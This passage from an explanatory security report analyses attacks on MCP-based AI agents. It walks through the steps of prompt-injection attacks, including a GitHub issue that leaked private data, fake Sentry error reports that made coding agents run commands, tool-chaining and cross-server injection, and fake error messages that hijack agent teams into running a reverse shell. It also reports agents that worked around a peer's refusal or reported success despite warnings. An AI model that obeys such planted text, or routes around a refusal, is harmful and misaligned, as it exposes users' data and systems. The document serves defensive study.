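A host could prevent any content from one server from influencing calls to another. But this would also block ordinary work, such as using one server to read a database's settings from a file and another to query the database. Maloyan and Namiot measured how this restriction affects attacks and legitimate tasks.

| Rule for data moving between servers | Attack success rate | Tasks completed |
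|---|---|---|
| No restriction (MCP's default) | 61.3% | 94.2% |
| The user must approve it | 31.7% | 87.4% |
| Never allowed | 8.7% | 61.8% |

Asking the user seems like a good trade-off, since it nearly halved the attack success rate and lowered task completion by only 6.8 percentage points. Moving from there to strict isolation lowered attack success by another 23.0 points, but it also lowered task completion by another 25.6 points, so more than a third of all tasks failed.

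This trade-off depends on users reading every request carefully, as the experiment assumed. Maloyan and Namiot warn that people who see many requests may click "Allow" out of habit. The WhatsApp demonstration showed that even careful reading doesn't always help. Instructing the model never to pass data between servers without confirmation was easier but less effective, lowering the rate from 61.3% to 47.2%.

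The MCP specification puts composability ahead of isolation. Maloyan and Namiot don't argue that this was wrong, but they object that the specification makes the choice for users and gives them no way to set a stricter policy.

### Signed claims about servers

Under the original specification, a server told the client what kinds of features it offered, and the client had no way to check. A server that claimed only to supply documents could later send sampling requests. Maloyan and Namiot propose an extension called AttestMCP, which works as follows:

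1. A certificate authority, run by a platform company such as Anthropic or JetBrains, issues the server a signed certificate listing the features it may use. A company proves that it controls its Internet domain, and a volunteer developer proves control of an account at a package registry.
2. The server adds a cryptographic code, a time and a one-time number to each message, so that outsiders can't forge, alter or replay it.
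3. Sampling requests carry a label that names the server they came from, so that the client can tell them from the user's own words.
4. The host asks the user before data moves from one server to another.

The listed features that the paper calls capabilities are not capabilities in Hardy's sense, because the certificate specifies that a server may offer tools but not which files or accounts those tools may reach.

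AttestMCP reduced the overall attack success rate from 52.8% to 12.4%. It added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds per message, which is negligible beside the half-second or more a model takes to respond.

The signatures probably account for little of the protection, because a hostile server with a valid certificate can sign hostile text. Isolation between servers must account for much of it, but how many tasks that isolation prevents agents from completing is uncertain. AttestMCP is supposed to rely on user approval by default, which left the success rate of attacks between servers at 31.7% in the isolation test. Yet the evaluation of AttestMCP reports 8.7%, exactly the figure for strict isolation. If the evaluation used the strict setting, that level of protection would also prevent agents from completing about a third of the tasks they now complete. The evaluation doesn't report a task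 completion rate that would show which setting it used.

Maloyan and Namiot also did not test AttestMCP against attackers trying to get around it. Adoption would be a problem too, because existing servers have no certificates. Users who want to keep those servers would have to accept unsigned ones, which removes most of the protection.

### One launch command in many products

Many developers build on MCP's official software development kits (SDKs), so a weakness in the SDKs can appear in otherwise unrelated products. *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains*, an April 2026 report by the security company OX Security, describes the way the SDKs start local servers as such a weakness.

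To start a local server, one on the same machine as the host, the client gives the SDK a command and its arguments, and the SDK has the operating system run them, as the security company Cantina explains. This is harmless if the command comes from the machine's owner, who could have typed it anyway. But some products let other people supply it:

1. A company runs a web application that lets visitors add their own MCP servers.
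2. A visitor enters some other command in place of one that starts a server.
3. The application passes the command to the SDK, and the company's machine runs it with the application's authority.

ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector* reports that researchers at OX Security found the problem in a feature of the program GPT Researcher. They later ran commands on six live commercial services. In the code editor Windsurf, hostile text that the agent read was enough to run a command, with no action by the user. The researchers also submitted a harmless imitation of a malicious server to 11 MCP registries, and nine accepted it.

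OX Security estimates that up to 200,000 installations are vulnerable. This is an upper limit, because an installation is at risk only if an outsider can influence its launch command. Three of the ten products it lists with individual flaws had a patch available.

OX Security wanted Anthropic to change the SDKs to run only approved commands, or only servers described in a manifest, a file that sets out in advance what to run. OX says Anthropic declined, called the behaviour "expected" and said that checking the input was the developer's responsibility. The Model Context Protocol project's security policy similarly states that a hostile local server can already run any code because the user has started it, and that the connection between client and server "is not a sandbox". ARMO, another security company, accepts that the research is real but points out that many developer tools have run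 commands from configuration files for years. Visual Studio Code, for example, can run a task defined in a project folder as soon as someone opens the folder.

Anthropic's position is convincing when the SDK runs on a programmer's own laptop, but less so when it runs in a web service that takes commands from strangers. The SDK can't easily distinguish the two because only the application has information about who is behind a program's request. Tymshare's operating system had the same limitation.

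A list of approved commands might not help much either. OX Security bypassed such a list in the product Upsonic by using npx, a launcher that downloads and runs other packages. Blocking npx would also block the many genuine servers that start with it. A manifest seems more promising because it would fix the arguments as well as the command, though users could no longer add any server they liked by typing a command. With SQL injection, safer defaults in shared software did more good than reminding each developer to be careful.

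### The same mistake in five servers

Similar flaws can appear in servers that share no code. *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Google, JPMorgan Chase, Weaviate, the French government's digital directorate and the Indonesian city of Tangerang all fixed a flaw called server-side request forgery. In each case, an MCP server accepted all or part of a web address from an agent and sent a request there without checking where it led. Anyone who could steer the agent could make the server contact machines on the organization's internal network, which outsiders can't reach. The server was a confused deputy whose authority came from its position inside the network.

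A server at JPMorgan had two tools for fetching pages, one that checked each address against an approved list and one that fetched any address. Google's flaw was in a widely applicable toolbox for connecting agents to databases, and it scored 8.0 out of 10 on the usual severity scale. Google's fix included lists of allowed and blocked addresses.

Syed Anas Mohiuddin, an independent researcher, reported all five flaws. Mohiuddin had predicted in May that teams sharing no code or owner would make the same mistake, and regards the problem as structural. In a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many Internet standards, Mohiuddin argues that such flaws arise because the MCP specification has no binding security requirements. This is overstated, since the current specification has binding rules about sign-in, for example. Five cases also can't show that MCP makes request forgery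 more common, because ordinary web applications had the flaw long before. But with MCP, a model now often chooses the address, and may have found it in a stranger's document.

For *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) searched the public Internet for vulnerable servers in July 2026, confirmed 640 MCP servers, and tested 414 of them. Automated tests found signs of request forgery in 29. One of these took 11.9 seconds instead of 0.3 to respond when asked to fetch the address where cloud machines collect their credentials, which suggests that the server could reach that address. After checking by hand, Padilla reported 68 vulnerabilities of all kinds. Based on their names and descriptions, 687 tools on the 640 servers appeared to let anyone run commands without logging in.

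The study also found that 380 of the 414 servers (91.8%) lacked OAuth, the standard system for letting one service act on a user's behalf at another. Some of these used fixed tokens or keys instead, so not all were open to everyone. The sample also favours open servers, because Padilla excluded those that rejected the tests. In the one scan that included those servers, 106 of 464 (22.8%) had tools that anyone could use without credentials.

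Padilla explains that MCP's designers had mainly local servers in mind, and on a single machine the operating system controls access. Connections over the Internet came later, and sign-in remained optional. Many of the servers also seem to be experiments, since 41.6% of the 464 that Padilla found on 21 July were gone three days later. A shared standard lets a developer offer a database or a command line to any agent in the world within minutes, without having to consider who should have access.

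### What the July 2026 specification changed

The July 2026 revision removed sessions so that any copy of a server could answer any request. It also changed several rules that affect security.

One of them allows a server to ask the user for something only while it is handling a request from the client. Earlier versions only recommended this, according to the Model Context Protocol (2026) announcement of the release candidate. The server returns an unfinished result that contains a question, such as whether to delete three files, and the client sends the original request again with the answer attached. Each question therefore traces back to something the user or the agent started. A hostile server can still ask a misleading question, but only after an agent calls it.

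Sampling, the attack route with the highest success rate in Maloyan and Namiot's tests, is being phased out. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) advises developers to connect directly to a model provider rather than add sampling to new software. But sampling will keep working for at least twelve months, so removing the risk now requires disabling sampling in the host.

Sign-in needed attention because one MCP client often connects to many servers. When a user connects a new server, the client sends the user to an authorization server, which checks who the user is and returns a one-time code. The client then exchanges the code for access. In a mix-up attack, an attacker who controls one authorization server tricks the client into treating a code from an honest authorization server as if it came from the attacker's, so the client sends the code to the attacker. Tigera's *MCP's Auth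 Hardening* notes that the attacker doesn't need to break any cryptography. Under the new rules, authorization servers should include their identity in the response, and clients must check that it matches the one they expected. Clients can still accept a response without an identity, though the maintainers plan to end this in a later version. Clients must also no longer use credentials from one authorization server with another.

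Requests over the Internet must now give their method and the name of the tool in headers, outside the body. A gateway, a checkpoint between an organization's agents and the servers they use, can therefore block a call to `delete_file` without reading the body. Servers reject requests whose headers and body don't match, because otherwise an attacker could put a harmless tool name in the header and a dangerous one in the body.

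Because the revision removed sessions, a server that needs to remember something, such as a shopping basket, now gives the model an identifier to send back with later calls. The maintainers like this because the model can pass identifiers from one tool to another. Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, objects that the identifier is then just text in the conversation, which an injected instruction can steal or replace. The identifier works like a capability only while nobody else can read it, and an agent's context doesn't keep it private. The server therefore has to check on every call that the identifier belongs to the signed-in user. The Internet company Akamai credits the revision with ending session hijacking and unsolicited prompts from servers, but says that developers now have to build the critical security boundaries themselves.

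The revision did not address the largest effect in Maloyan and Namiot's comparison. Text from every server can still enter the same context, and each host determines which servers to keep apart, when to prompt the user and what to show.

Tool annotations, which indicate whether a tool only reads data or can also destroy it, don't guarantee how the tool will behave, because a server can mislabel its tools. The maintainers' post on annotations recommends network controls or a sandbox for anyone who needs a guarantee. It also reports that, as of March 2026, most clients treated installation as the only trust decision, and none displayed annotations when asking the user for approval.

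### Who is able to stop an attack

Anthropic leaves developers to secure launch commands, and the framework makers who rejected Shaikh and Montaruli's reports left hosts and users to deal with hostile descriptions. *MCP-DPT* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to settle who is responsible for preventing each attack. It divides an MCP system into six layers: the model's provider, the host, the client, the server, the network, and the registries and other suppliers. It assigns each attack to the earliest layer with enough information and authority to prevent it, with another layer as a fallback.

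They sorted existing defences in the same way and found that most protect tools, with large gaps at the host, the network and the suppliers. The researchers made the assignments by their own judgement and didn't test whether a defence works better in the recommended place. Still, it is useful to ask which part of the system has enough information to prevent an attack. In an attack that spreads between servers, no single server has access to what the others have put into the context. The host has access to all the tools and every call the model requests, and it can block a call before it runs. By the same reasoning, the application should check launch commands, because it can identify who supplied them, and the SDK should be the fallback.

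The host is best placed to act, but doing so puts it at a disadvantage. A host that puts barriers between servers will complete fewer tasks and prompt users more often than its competitors, and most of its users will never know that the barriers protected them from an attack.

### One place to fix, log and enforce rules

These problems would remain without a standard. In the example of ten applications and fifty tools, each of the 500 hand-written connectors that MCP replaces would start programs, sign in and report errors in its own way. Some would be safer than MCP and some much worse, and finding out which would take 500 separate reviews. MCP servers all answer the same requests, so Padilla could test hundreds of them with one set of tools.

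Shared SDKs also spread fixes to more products. All four main SDKs supported the July rules on the day of release, according to the Model Context Protocol announcement, so a developer could get the new checks by updating a library. Network operators had no similarly easy way to adopt route-origin validation. Under the project's security policy, maintainers who receive a report of a flaw in one SDK check whether the others have it too, so that they can release the fixes together. But an unsafe default in an SDK reaches just as many products as a fix.

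The standard also helps with logging. The July specification standardized the names of the fields that carry tracing data, so an investigator can follow a call from the host through the client and the server to whatever the server contacts next. In a case like the WhatsApp attack, though, this record would not show which tool's description led the model to send the message.

An organization can also enforce rules for all its agents at a gateway. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* specifies one that limits how often agents can call tools, requires approval for some calls, scans responses and compares each tool's definition with an earlier version. If any of these checks breaks down, the gateway must block the call. Anthropic also lets a company's administrators control connections centrally by approving an MCP connector once for everyone, using the groups in the company's sign-in system.

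The most valuable rules would cover combinations of tools. The maintainers' post gives the example of blocking any tool that reaches the outside world once a session has read private data, which would break up the "lethal trifecta". The gateway would need to know which tools read private data and which reach the outside world, but the annotations that label them are unreliable. A company can make sure the labels are true on servers it runs itself, but someone who has installed a stranger's server can't. Users also may not want such limits. GitHub's MCP server has a read-only mode, and only about 17% of its users turn it on.

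A gateway also controls only the calls that pass through it. Many coding agents can run commands through a built-in tool, without an MCP server, and an agent that can run any command can usually send data anywhere.

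## Hostile text passed on by an honest tool

The trivia server could mislead Cursor's agent only because the user had installed it. The following month, in May 2025, Invariant Labs showed that an attack can work without the user installing a hostile server. The victim's only MCP server was GitHub's official one, and it worked as its developers intended. Invariant Labs' earlier WhatsApp message experiment had also used no hostile server, but the attacker needed the victim's phone number, whereas the GitHub attack required only a public web page.

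### An issue from a stranger

GitHub is a website where programmers keep code in repositories, which can be public or private. Anyone with an account can open an issue in a public repository, usually to report a bug. A pull request is a proposed change to the files, and anyone can read the pull requests in a public repository.

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes an attack on a demonstration account with several private repositories and one public one, which held a Pacman game. Willison's *GitHub MCP Exploited* quotes the issue the attacker posted. In it, the attacker praised the project, said its author was "not widely recognized" and suggested fixing this by reading the README in each of the author's repositories and then adding a chapter about the author. The owner later asked Claude 4 Opus, running in Claude Desktop, to look at the project's open issues.

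| What happened | Component that acted | Whose authority | Why nothing blocked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger posted the issue | GitHub's website | The stranger's | Anyone can open an issue in a public repository |
| The agent asked for the open issues | The model, through the host | The owner's | The owner had requested this |
| The text of the issue reached the model | GitHub's MCP server | The owner's | Returning issues is the tool's job |
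| The agent read the private repositories | The model, through the same server | The owner's | Owners can read their own files |
| The agent put what it had read into a public pull request | The model, through the same server | The owner's | Owners can propose changes to their own projects |
| The stranger could read the pull request | GitHub's website | Any visitor's | The repository was public |

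The pull request revealed the names of private repositories, the owner's salary and a plan to move to South America.

GitHub does check permissions, and every check passed. As Heise's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains, the MCP server works through the user's account, so GitHub treated each request as the owner's. The agent was a confused deputy with access to both public and private repositories. The calls themselves were ordinary, and an owner who wanted a public page about all their projects could have requested the same ones. They were wrong because a stranger had requested them, but a tool call doesn't record who prompted it.

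By default, Claude Desktop asks the user to approve each tool call, so an attentive owner could have refused the pull request. According to DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP*, the researchers suspect that many users choose "always allow" instead. Products are also moving towards asking for approval less often. Willison notes that Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans now default to auto mode, in which Claude Code carries out many actions without asking.

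Invariant Labs argues that GitHub can't solve the problem by patching its server. It proposes a rule, enforced outside the model, that limits each session to one repository. The rule would have stopped the agent when it first tried to open a private repository, but it would also prevent an agent from updating a shared library and the programs that use it in one session. Invariant Labs sells the software that enforces the rule, though an owner could get much of the same protection by giving the agent an access token for only the public repository. GitHub's read-only mode, which few people use, would have blocked the pull request.

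In August 2025 GitHub added a partial defence to the server, which now scans tool calls involving public repositories for secrets such as passwords and access keys (GitHub, 2025). Software can find keys because they tend to have a recognizable format. The scan would probably have let this pull request through, because a salary is just a number in a sentence.

### A fake error report

In June 2026 the security company Tenet Security published a similar attack on coding agents, which it called "agentjacking". It used Sentry, a service that collects error reports from companies' websites and apps. Muncaster (2026), in *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents*, sets out the steps:

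1. The attacker copies a key from the code of a company's website. The key is public on purpose, because visitors' browsers need it to send error reports to Sentry.
2. The attacker uses the key to send a false report. Its text includes a command, formatted to look like Sentry's own advice on fixing the error.
3. A developer at the company asks a coding agent to fix the unresolved errors.
4. The agent requests them through Sentry's MCP server, which returns the false report along with the real ones.
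5. The agent runs the command on the developer's computer, with everything the developer's account can reach.

Sentry relayed the text, and Claude Code, Cursor and OpenAI's Codex acted on it. According to Hackread's *Agentjacking*, the command in Tenet's tests downloaded and ran a harmless package. A malicious package could have collected the developer's cloud keys and GitHub credentials. Unlike the server in the GitHub case, which both delivered the hostile text and carried out the theft, Sentry's server could only supply text. The damage came from the agent's ability to run commands.

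The Next Web's *Agentjacking* gives Tenet's success rate in controlled tests as 85% but omits the number of attempts. Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) reports that more than 100 agents acted on the false errors, while Hackread reports that agents at more than 100 organizations did. Tenet also counted 2,388 organizations as exposed because it found a usable Sentry key for each, which an attacker could use to send a false report. The count doesn't show whether their developers let an agent read the reports or whether anyone attacked them. CPO Magazine's *Over 100 AI Coding Agents Taken Over Via New “Agentjacking” Attack* describes it as unclear whether criminals had used the method.

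Even so, 85% is far above the rates of less than 2% for Anthropic's newest models in Shaikh and Montaruli's tests of poisoned tools. The press reports don't name the models behind the three agents, so older or weaker models may account for some of the gap. The developer's request probably matters too. A trivia tool's description has no legitimate reason to include instructions about WhatsApp, but a developer who asks an agent to fix the errors in Sentry wants it to follow sensible advice in the error reports. The agents ran the command even when their instructions told them to ignore untrusted data, but obeying that instruction literally would have kept them from doing most of the job.

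Tenet told Sentry about the problem on 3 June. Sentry acknowledged it but declined to fix the cause, which it called "technically not defensible". It added a filter for the particular text Tenet had used, but this does little because an attacker can reword the text. Sentry has a point about the cause, since it must accept reports from strangers' browsers and can't tell a real crash from an invented one. But it could separate the reporter's words from its own advice more clearly. Tenet's false section worked partly because the MCP server's output made the two look the same. None of the press reports quotes a reply from Anthropic, Cursor or OpenAI. Tenet, which sells protection for agents, released a free set of protective settings for Claude Code and Cursor.

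### Tools that come with a web page

Developers choose to connect GitHub or Sentry. WebMCP, a newer standard based on the same idea, lets a website offer tools to any AI agent in a visitor's browser. A shop could offer a catalogue search tool, so the agent doesn't have to find the search box and type in it. The agent may find new tools on each site it visits, often while the user is signed in there. As of September 2026, WebMCP was still in an origin trial, a public test that websites sign up for.

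Google (2026) warns people who build such agents about two kinds of attack. In one, a hostile website hides instructions in its tool definitions, which is tool poisoning except that nothing has to be installed. In the other, an honest website's tool returns text that someone else wrote, such as a customer's comment containing instructions. Chang, Yu and Yeh (2026) identify a mixture of the two, in which a third party's script running on the page adds tools mid-session. Many sites load outside scripts for advertising or statistics, so an honest owner may not know every tool the page offers.

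Google (2026) recommends that websites offering tools put a label called `untrustedContentHint` on any tool that returns users' comments or other outside material. Labels are better suited to this kind of attack than to tool poisoning, where the server is hostile and can lie about its tools. An honest shop has good reason to label its reviews correctly. The label is optional, though, and it covers everything the tool returns, so a price from the shop's own database and a stranger's review below it get the same warning.

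The agent then has to act on the label. It can put untrusted text between special markers, but an attacker may be able to imitate them. It can also convert the text to Base64, a code made of letters, digits and a few symbols, in which a fake marker can't appear. This makes the text about a third longer. The model still has to decode the comment to use it, so the hidden order still reaches the model, but with a clearer sign of where it came from.

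Google's guidance therefore adds fixed rules outside the model. The agent should be able to reach only the sites its task requires, and should ask the user before it changes anything important. Google also uses a second model to check the actions that Chrome's own agent plans. This model doesn't read the web pages, so a hostile comment can't influence it directly.

These defences would have had mixed results against the two earlier attacks. A limit on sites wouldn't have protected the private repositories, because they are on the same site as the public one. The checking model might well have flagged that attack, since a request to list issues gives no reason to open a pull request about the user's salary. The Sentry attack would have been harder to detect, because running a diagnostic command is a plausible way to fix an error.

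### Three ingredients for theft

The attacks all involve the "lethal trifecta" of private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. Willison applied the term to the GitHub case on the day the case became public.

| Case | Private data | Untrusted content | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | The owner's private repositories | An issue in the public repository | A public pull request |
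| Agentjacking | Keys and code on the developer's computer | An error report | A command that uses the network |
| Agent in a browser | Accounts the user is signed in to | Comments and reviews | A form or tool that sends text |

The attacker's way of getting data out is the easiest part of the attack to overlook. It can be a tool that makes web requests, an image that the agent's reply causes the browser to load, or even a link, if the user clicks on it.

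*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) lists more than a dozen products in which researchers found this weakness between 2023 and 2025, including ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft Copilot. The vendors usually fixed it quickly by blocking the route through which stolen data could be sent out. A company can do that in its own product because it knows all the parts. When users combine tools from different sources, no vendor can do it for them, so Willison advises avoiding the trifecta altogether. Some vendors say their filters catch 95% of attacks, but Willison calls 95% "very much a failing grade" in web security.

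The advice is sound, but following it means giving up useful features. An assistant that reads and replies to email has all three ingredients, and most people who want an assistant want one that does this. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 128 papers, describes the same trade-off more generally. It rates agents on seven scales, including how far the agent relies on outside data, how much sensitive data it can reach and how powerful its actions are. Moving up each scale makes an agent more useful but adds risk. The ratings classify designs and don't measure how often attacks succeed.

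The trifecta also covers only theft. If an agent can delete files, one hostile message can be enough to cause harm, even if the agent has no private data and no way to send data out. An attack on an agent with all three ingredients may still fail, because the best models now ignore most hostile text. Willison wrote in June 2025 that an attacker could "easily" trick such an agent, which was more accurate then than it would be now. The trifecta is better used to test what an attacker could steal if the model failed.

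### The tool that completes the set

A company might give an agent one tool for reading internal documents and another for reading customers' support requests. A hostile request could make the agent open a confidential document, but the agent would have nowhere to send it. If someone then adds a third tool that posts updates to the company's public status page, a hostile request could make the agent publish the document there. Someone reviewing only the new tool might miss this risk, because the tool is simple and can't read anything private.

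Adding a single tool can create many dangerous combinations at once. Suppose an agent has four tools that reach private data, three that read untrusted content and none that can send anything out. It has no dangerous trio, because that requires one tool of each kind. Adding one outgoing tool creates 4 × 3 × 1 = 12 dangerous trios. Removing that tool eliminates all 12, whereas removing one of the private-data tools eliminates only three.

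Zha, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Smith in Action*, found a real example in a widely used MCP server that operates a web browser. One of its tools opens a page, a second clicks on page elements and a third uploads a file. The first two can load a stranger's page and open its file-selection box, but only the third can read the user's files. In a test, the three together sent a file from the computer to a website the researchers controlled. The vendor considered the researchers' report outside the project's security scope, but about two weeks later it fixed the problem by changing how the upload tool handles file locations.

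An attacker can get around a restriction by combining two tools. Zha and colleagues describe a server where one tool runs commands but refuses dangerous ones, such as deleting files, and another writes text to a file. An attacker can have the second tool write the forbidden command into a script, then ask the first to run the script. The first tool checks only the request, which contains just the script's name.

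*Les Dissonances*, a 2025 study by Li, Cui and colleagues, describes two ways tools attached to the same agent can affect each other. In cross-tool harvesting, one tool collects data that belongs to another's work, while in cross-tool polluting it corrupts what the other relies on. For example, a currency converter could harvest the user's full travel plans from the calendar tool by asking for them, and pollute a booking tool's result by returning a false exchange rate. The trivia server did both to the WhatsApp server. Zha and colleagues summarize the study as showing that both tool descriptions and interactions between tools can leak information or redirect the agent's work.

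### A scan of 10,121 servers

Zha and colleagues also built a program, SCAN-MCP, to find such combinations automatically. It analysed the code of 10,121 MCP servers with 90,200 tools, collected between April and July 2025. For each tool, a language model identified where data could come in and what the tool could do with it. The model then judged, for every ordered pair of tools on a server, whether the first could supply something the second would use, such as a file, or make the second possible. Ordinary software joined the linked pairs into chains of up to four tools and kept those that began with untrusted input and ended in a risky action.

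The scan produced 27,123 reports of possible flaws, of which 8,422 (31.05%) involved a chain of tools. Zha and colleagues stress that these figures are counts of the program's reports, not measures of how common confirmed flaws are. Some reports may describe the same defect, and grouping similar ones reduces the 8,422 to 6,848.

To find out how many reports were right, the researchers sampled 100 servers and tried to reproduce each reported attack by hand on an isolated machine.

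| Reports from the 100 servers | Reported | Confirmed | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws in a single tool | 130 | 105 | 80.8% |
| Chains of tools | 20 | 19 | 95.0% |
| Total | 150 | 124 | 82.7% |

They then repeated the 19 confirmed chains using only the last tool in each. None of the attacks worked, which is the study's best evidence that the combination of tools was the problem. A reviewer who tested only the final tool would have missed all 19. Three existing scanners, which examined tools one at a time, reported no chains.

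The 95% can't be extended to the other 8,400 reports, though, because servers with at least 50 tools produced 30.9% of all the chain reports but none of the 20 in the sample. A large server gives the model many more pairs to misjudge. The program also misses real chains. With its filters off, it found 27 confirmed chains on the same 100 servers instead of 19, but it made 96 reports to find them.

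The 19 chains were on nine of the 100 servers, which suggests that perhaps one server in ten had a combination someone could exploit in a test. This is the closest the study comes to measuring prevalence, but the figure is rough and the servers are now over a year old. The attacker in these tests could also call the tools directly or through ordinary prompts, while a stranger who can only leave text for the agent to read would first have to get the model to make the calls.

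More importantly, the scan looked for chains only within a single server. A server with nine tools has 9 × 8 = 72 ordered pairs, so five such servers have 360 pairs that stay within a server. An agent connected to all five has 45 tools and 45 × 44 = 1,980 ordered pairs, of which 1,620 (82%) link tools on different servers. At the study's price of about $0.0004 a pair, asking a model about all 1,980 would cost less than a dollar. Confirming the chains it suggests would cost much more because analysts had to do that by hand. Another user's agent will also probably have a different set of tools to check.

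## Agent teams: a false error message and a faulty member

A model can call another agent instead of a tool. That agent makes its own plan, uses its own tools and reports back in prose, so the agent that delegated the work has to rely on the report. Most agent teams have an orchestrator that decides which agent or tool acts next, and several specialists, such as one that reads files and one that runs code. The orchestrator chooses each step partly based on what the specialists report, so a false report can redirect the whole team.

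Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025), in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, showed this with a fake error message. In the simplest version, the user has saved an email attachment as `file.txt` and asks the team what it contains.

1. The orchestrator asks the file-reading agent to open the file.
2. The file contains an imitation of a security error. It denies permission to view the file and adds that, to get a key, "you MUST run it as a Python file". Malicious Python code follows.
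3. The file-reading agent passes this on to the orchestrator, as it would any error.
4. The orchestrator tells the code-running agent to run the file.
5. The code opens a reverse shell, a connection through which the attacker can type commands on the user's computer.

Each agent did its usual job, and an orchestrator is useful largely because it tries another way after an error. Triedman and colleagues call the agents confused deputies, like Hardy's compiler. In a team, though, the agent that can run code receives the request from the orchestrator, and nothing in the request shows that a stranger wrote it.

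### Content and status reports

Triedman and colleagues distinguish two kinds of information that agents exchange. Data is content, such as the text of a file. Metadata is what the team uses to coordinate, such as status reports, error messages and progress updates. A cautious orchestrator can ignore an instruction in the text of a file, but it can't ignore errors and still do its job. The attack passes off data as metadata, much as a caller's whistle once passed for a signal from the telephone exchange.

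The paper defines the attack by its effect on the team's action trace, the sequence of actions its agents take. Let *A*₁ be the orchestrator, *A*₂ the file reader, *A*₃ the code runner and *d* the document. In simplified form, a normal run is

*A*₁ → *A*₂(*d*) → *A*₁,

in which the orchestrator delegates, the reader opens the document, and the orchestrator answers the user. With a hostile document *d′*, the run becomes

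*A*₁ → *A*₂(*d′*) → *A*₁ → *A*₃(*d′*).

The two runs are the same until the reader opens the document, after which the attacker determines the remaining actions. Triedman and colleagues call this control-flow hijacking, because the attacker changes which agents act and in what order. Someone who checked each agent separately would find nothing wrong, since the reader is allowed to read files and the code runner is allowed to run them.

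### Results on the models of 2024

Triedman and colleagues tested the frameworks AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT, using three ways of choosing the next agent in AutoGen. They used four models, though CrewAI worked only with the two from OpenAI. For each combination, they tried three fake errors with two wordings of the user's request and ran each variant ten times, for 60 runs per combination. They changed the code-running agent so that it recorded an attack instead of carrying it out.

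The table gives attack success rates for a web version, in which a page directs the team to download a malicious file. The last column shows how often three older prompt injection templates worked.

| Framework and orchestrator | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Older templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, Magentic-One | 58% | 88% | 88% | 33% | 0% |
| AutoGen, Selector | 65% | 98% | 78% | 38% | No figure |
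| AutoGen, Round-Robin | 73% | 100% | 73% | 60% | 1% |
| CrewAI, default | 62% | 43% | – | – | 0% |
| MetaGPT, Data Interpreter | 90% | 88% | 14% | 2% | 0% |

The averages across models that the paper prints don't match these figures, so the individual results are a better guide.

GPT-4o refused 72% of a user's direct requests for a reverse shell and never opened one, but teams built on GPT-4o complied in 58% to 90% of runs when the request arrived as an error message. The two Gemini models never refused the direct request, so their results are weaker evidence about teams.

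The attack's success also depended on how it reached the agents. In MetaGPT, GPT-4o ran the malicious code in 90% of runs that began with a web page but only 8% of those that began with a file already on the computer. In the other frameworks, the local file worked 68% to 97% of the time. Even a screenshot of the malicious page, which has no text for a filter to search, succeeded in 25% to 37% of AutoGen runs with GPT-4o.

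Triedman and colleagues regard this as a new kind of attack, distinct from prompt injection. *Hijacking multi-agent systems in your PajaMAS*, a post from the security company Trail of Bits, calls it a variant of prompt injection, which seems more accurate because the attacker still plants text for a model to obey. The near-zero results for the older templates don't settle which view is right, since those templates were not written for agent teams. In MCPTox, too, hostile text borrowed from another setting hardly ever worked. The results do show that a team could pass the injection tests of the time and still be easy to hijack.

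### When one agent objects

In several runs, an agent recognised the danger but the team went ahead anyway. In some CrewAI runs, the coding agent identified the code as malicious and wrote warnings into it, but reported success to the orchestrator. The orchestrator then told it to run the code, acting on the metadata (the success report) rather than the data (the code containing the warnings).

In an AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to produce malicious code. The file-reading agent then wrote its own reverse shell, with a comment warning that it was dangerous and should not be executed, and the code-running agent executed it. In another CrewAI run, the orchestrator decided that running the file might be unsafe. It created a dummy file to practise reading safely, noticed that this was not the file the user wanted, and ran the original.

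Triedman and colleagues don't report how often this happened, but the cases show a weakness in relying on each model's safety training. When a single agent refuses, the task usually stops, but an orchestrator can treat the refusal as one more failed attempt and look for another agent to do the work.

### What has changed since

Newer models resist prompt injection much better. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) adapted a standard set of prompt injection tests to teams in which an orchestrator delegates tasks to two to four specialists. With no defence beyond the models' own training, attacks succeeded in 36.1% of 949 attempts against GPT-4.1 and 24.6% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only 1.5% against Claude Fable 5 and none against GPT-5.5.

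A model can have a low rate without being resistant. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's was 2.1%, but its teams completed only 28% of ordinary tasks, so many attacks probably failed for the same reason the tasks did. Fable 5 refused many harmless tasks, perhaps because it associated the test environment with attacks. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that GPT-5.5's rate of zero may reflect the particular attacks in the benchmark, since attackers who adapt have had some success against every leading model. The results also can't be compared directly with those of 2025, because the benchmark's attacks aren't fake error messages.

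The same researchers found a problem that better models alone may not solve. They built a team on GPT-5.2 in which every agent used CaMeL, a design that fixes an agent's plan before any model reads untrusted data. The user asked the team to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague, Julie, on Slack. A hostile entry in the applicant database contained an instruction to send the data to an outside email address as well. The database agent and the orchestrator both kept to their plans, but the orchestrator's plan was to paste the summary into its request to a third agent that sends messages. That agent treated the whole request as its user's instructions and planned both a Slack message to Julie and an email to the attacker.

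Each agent met the security condition on its own, but the team did not, as McCullough found with noninterference. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, because untrusted data becomes a trusted instruction when it crosses from one agent to the next. It was rare in their benchmark, where attacks on teams of CaMeL agents succeeded at most 0.5% of the time with any model.

An ordinary team can make the same mistake without a planted error message. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026) logs a run with MiniMax-M2.5 in which the user asked for a memory file to be restored from a backup. The backup contained an instruction to delete a file called `trash.txt`, described as routine cleanup. One agent read the backup and changed nothing. The orchestrator passed the contents to a second agent, which saved the instruction to the team's memory, found the file and deleted it. No agent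 checked the instruction, and it was still in memory when the user returned for a second session.

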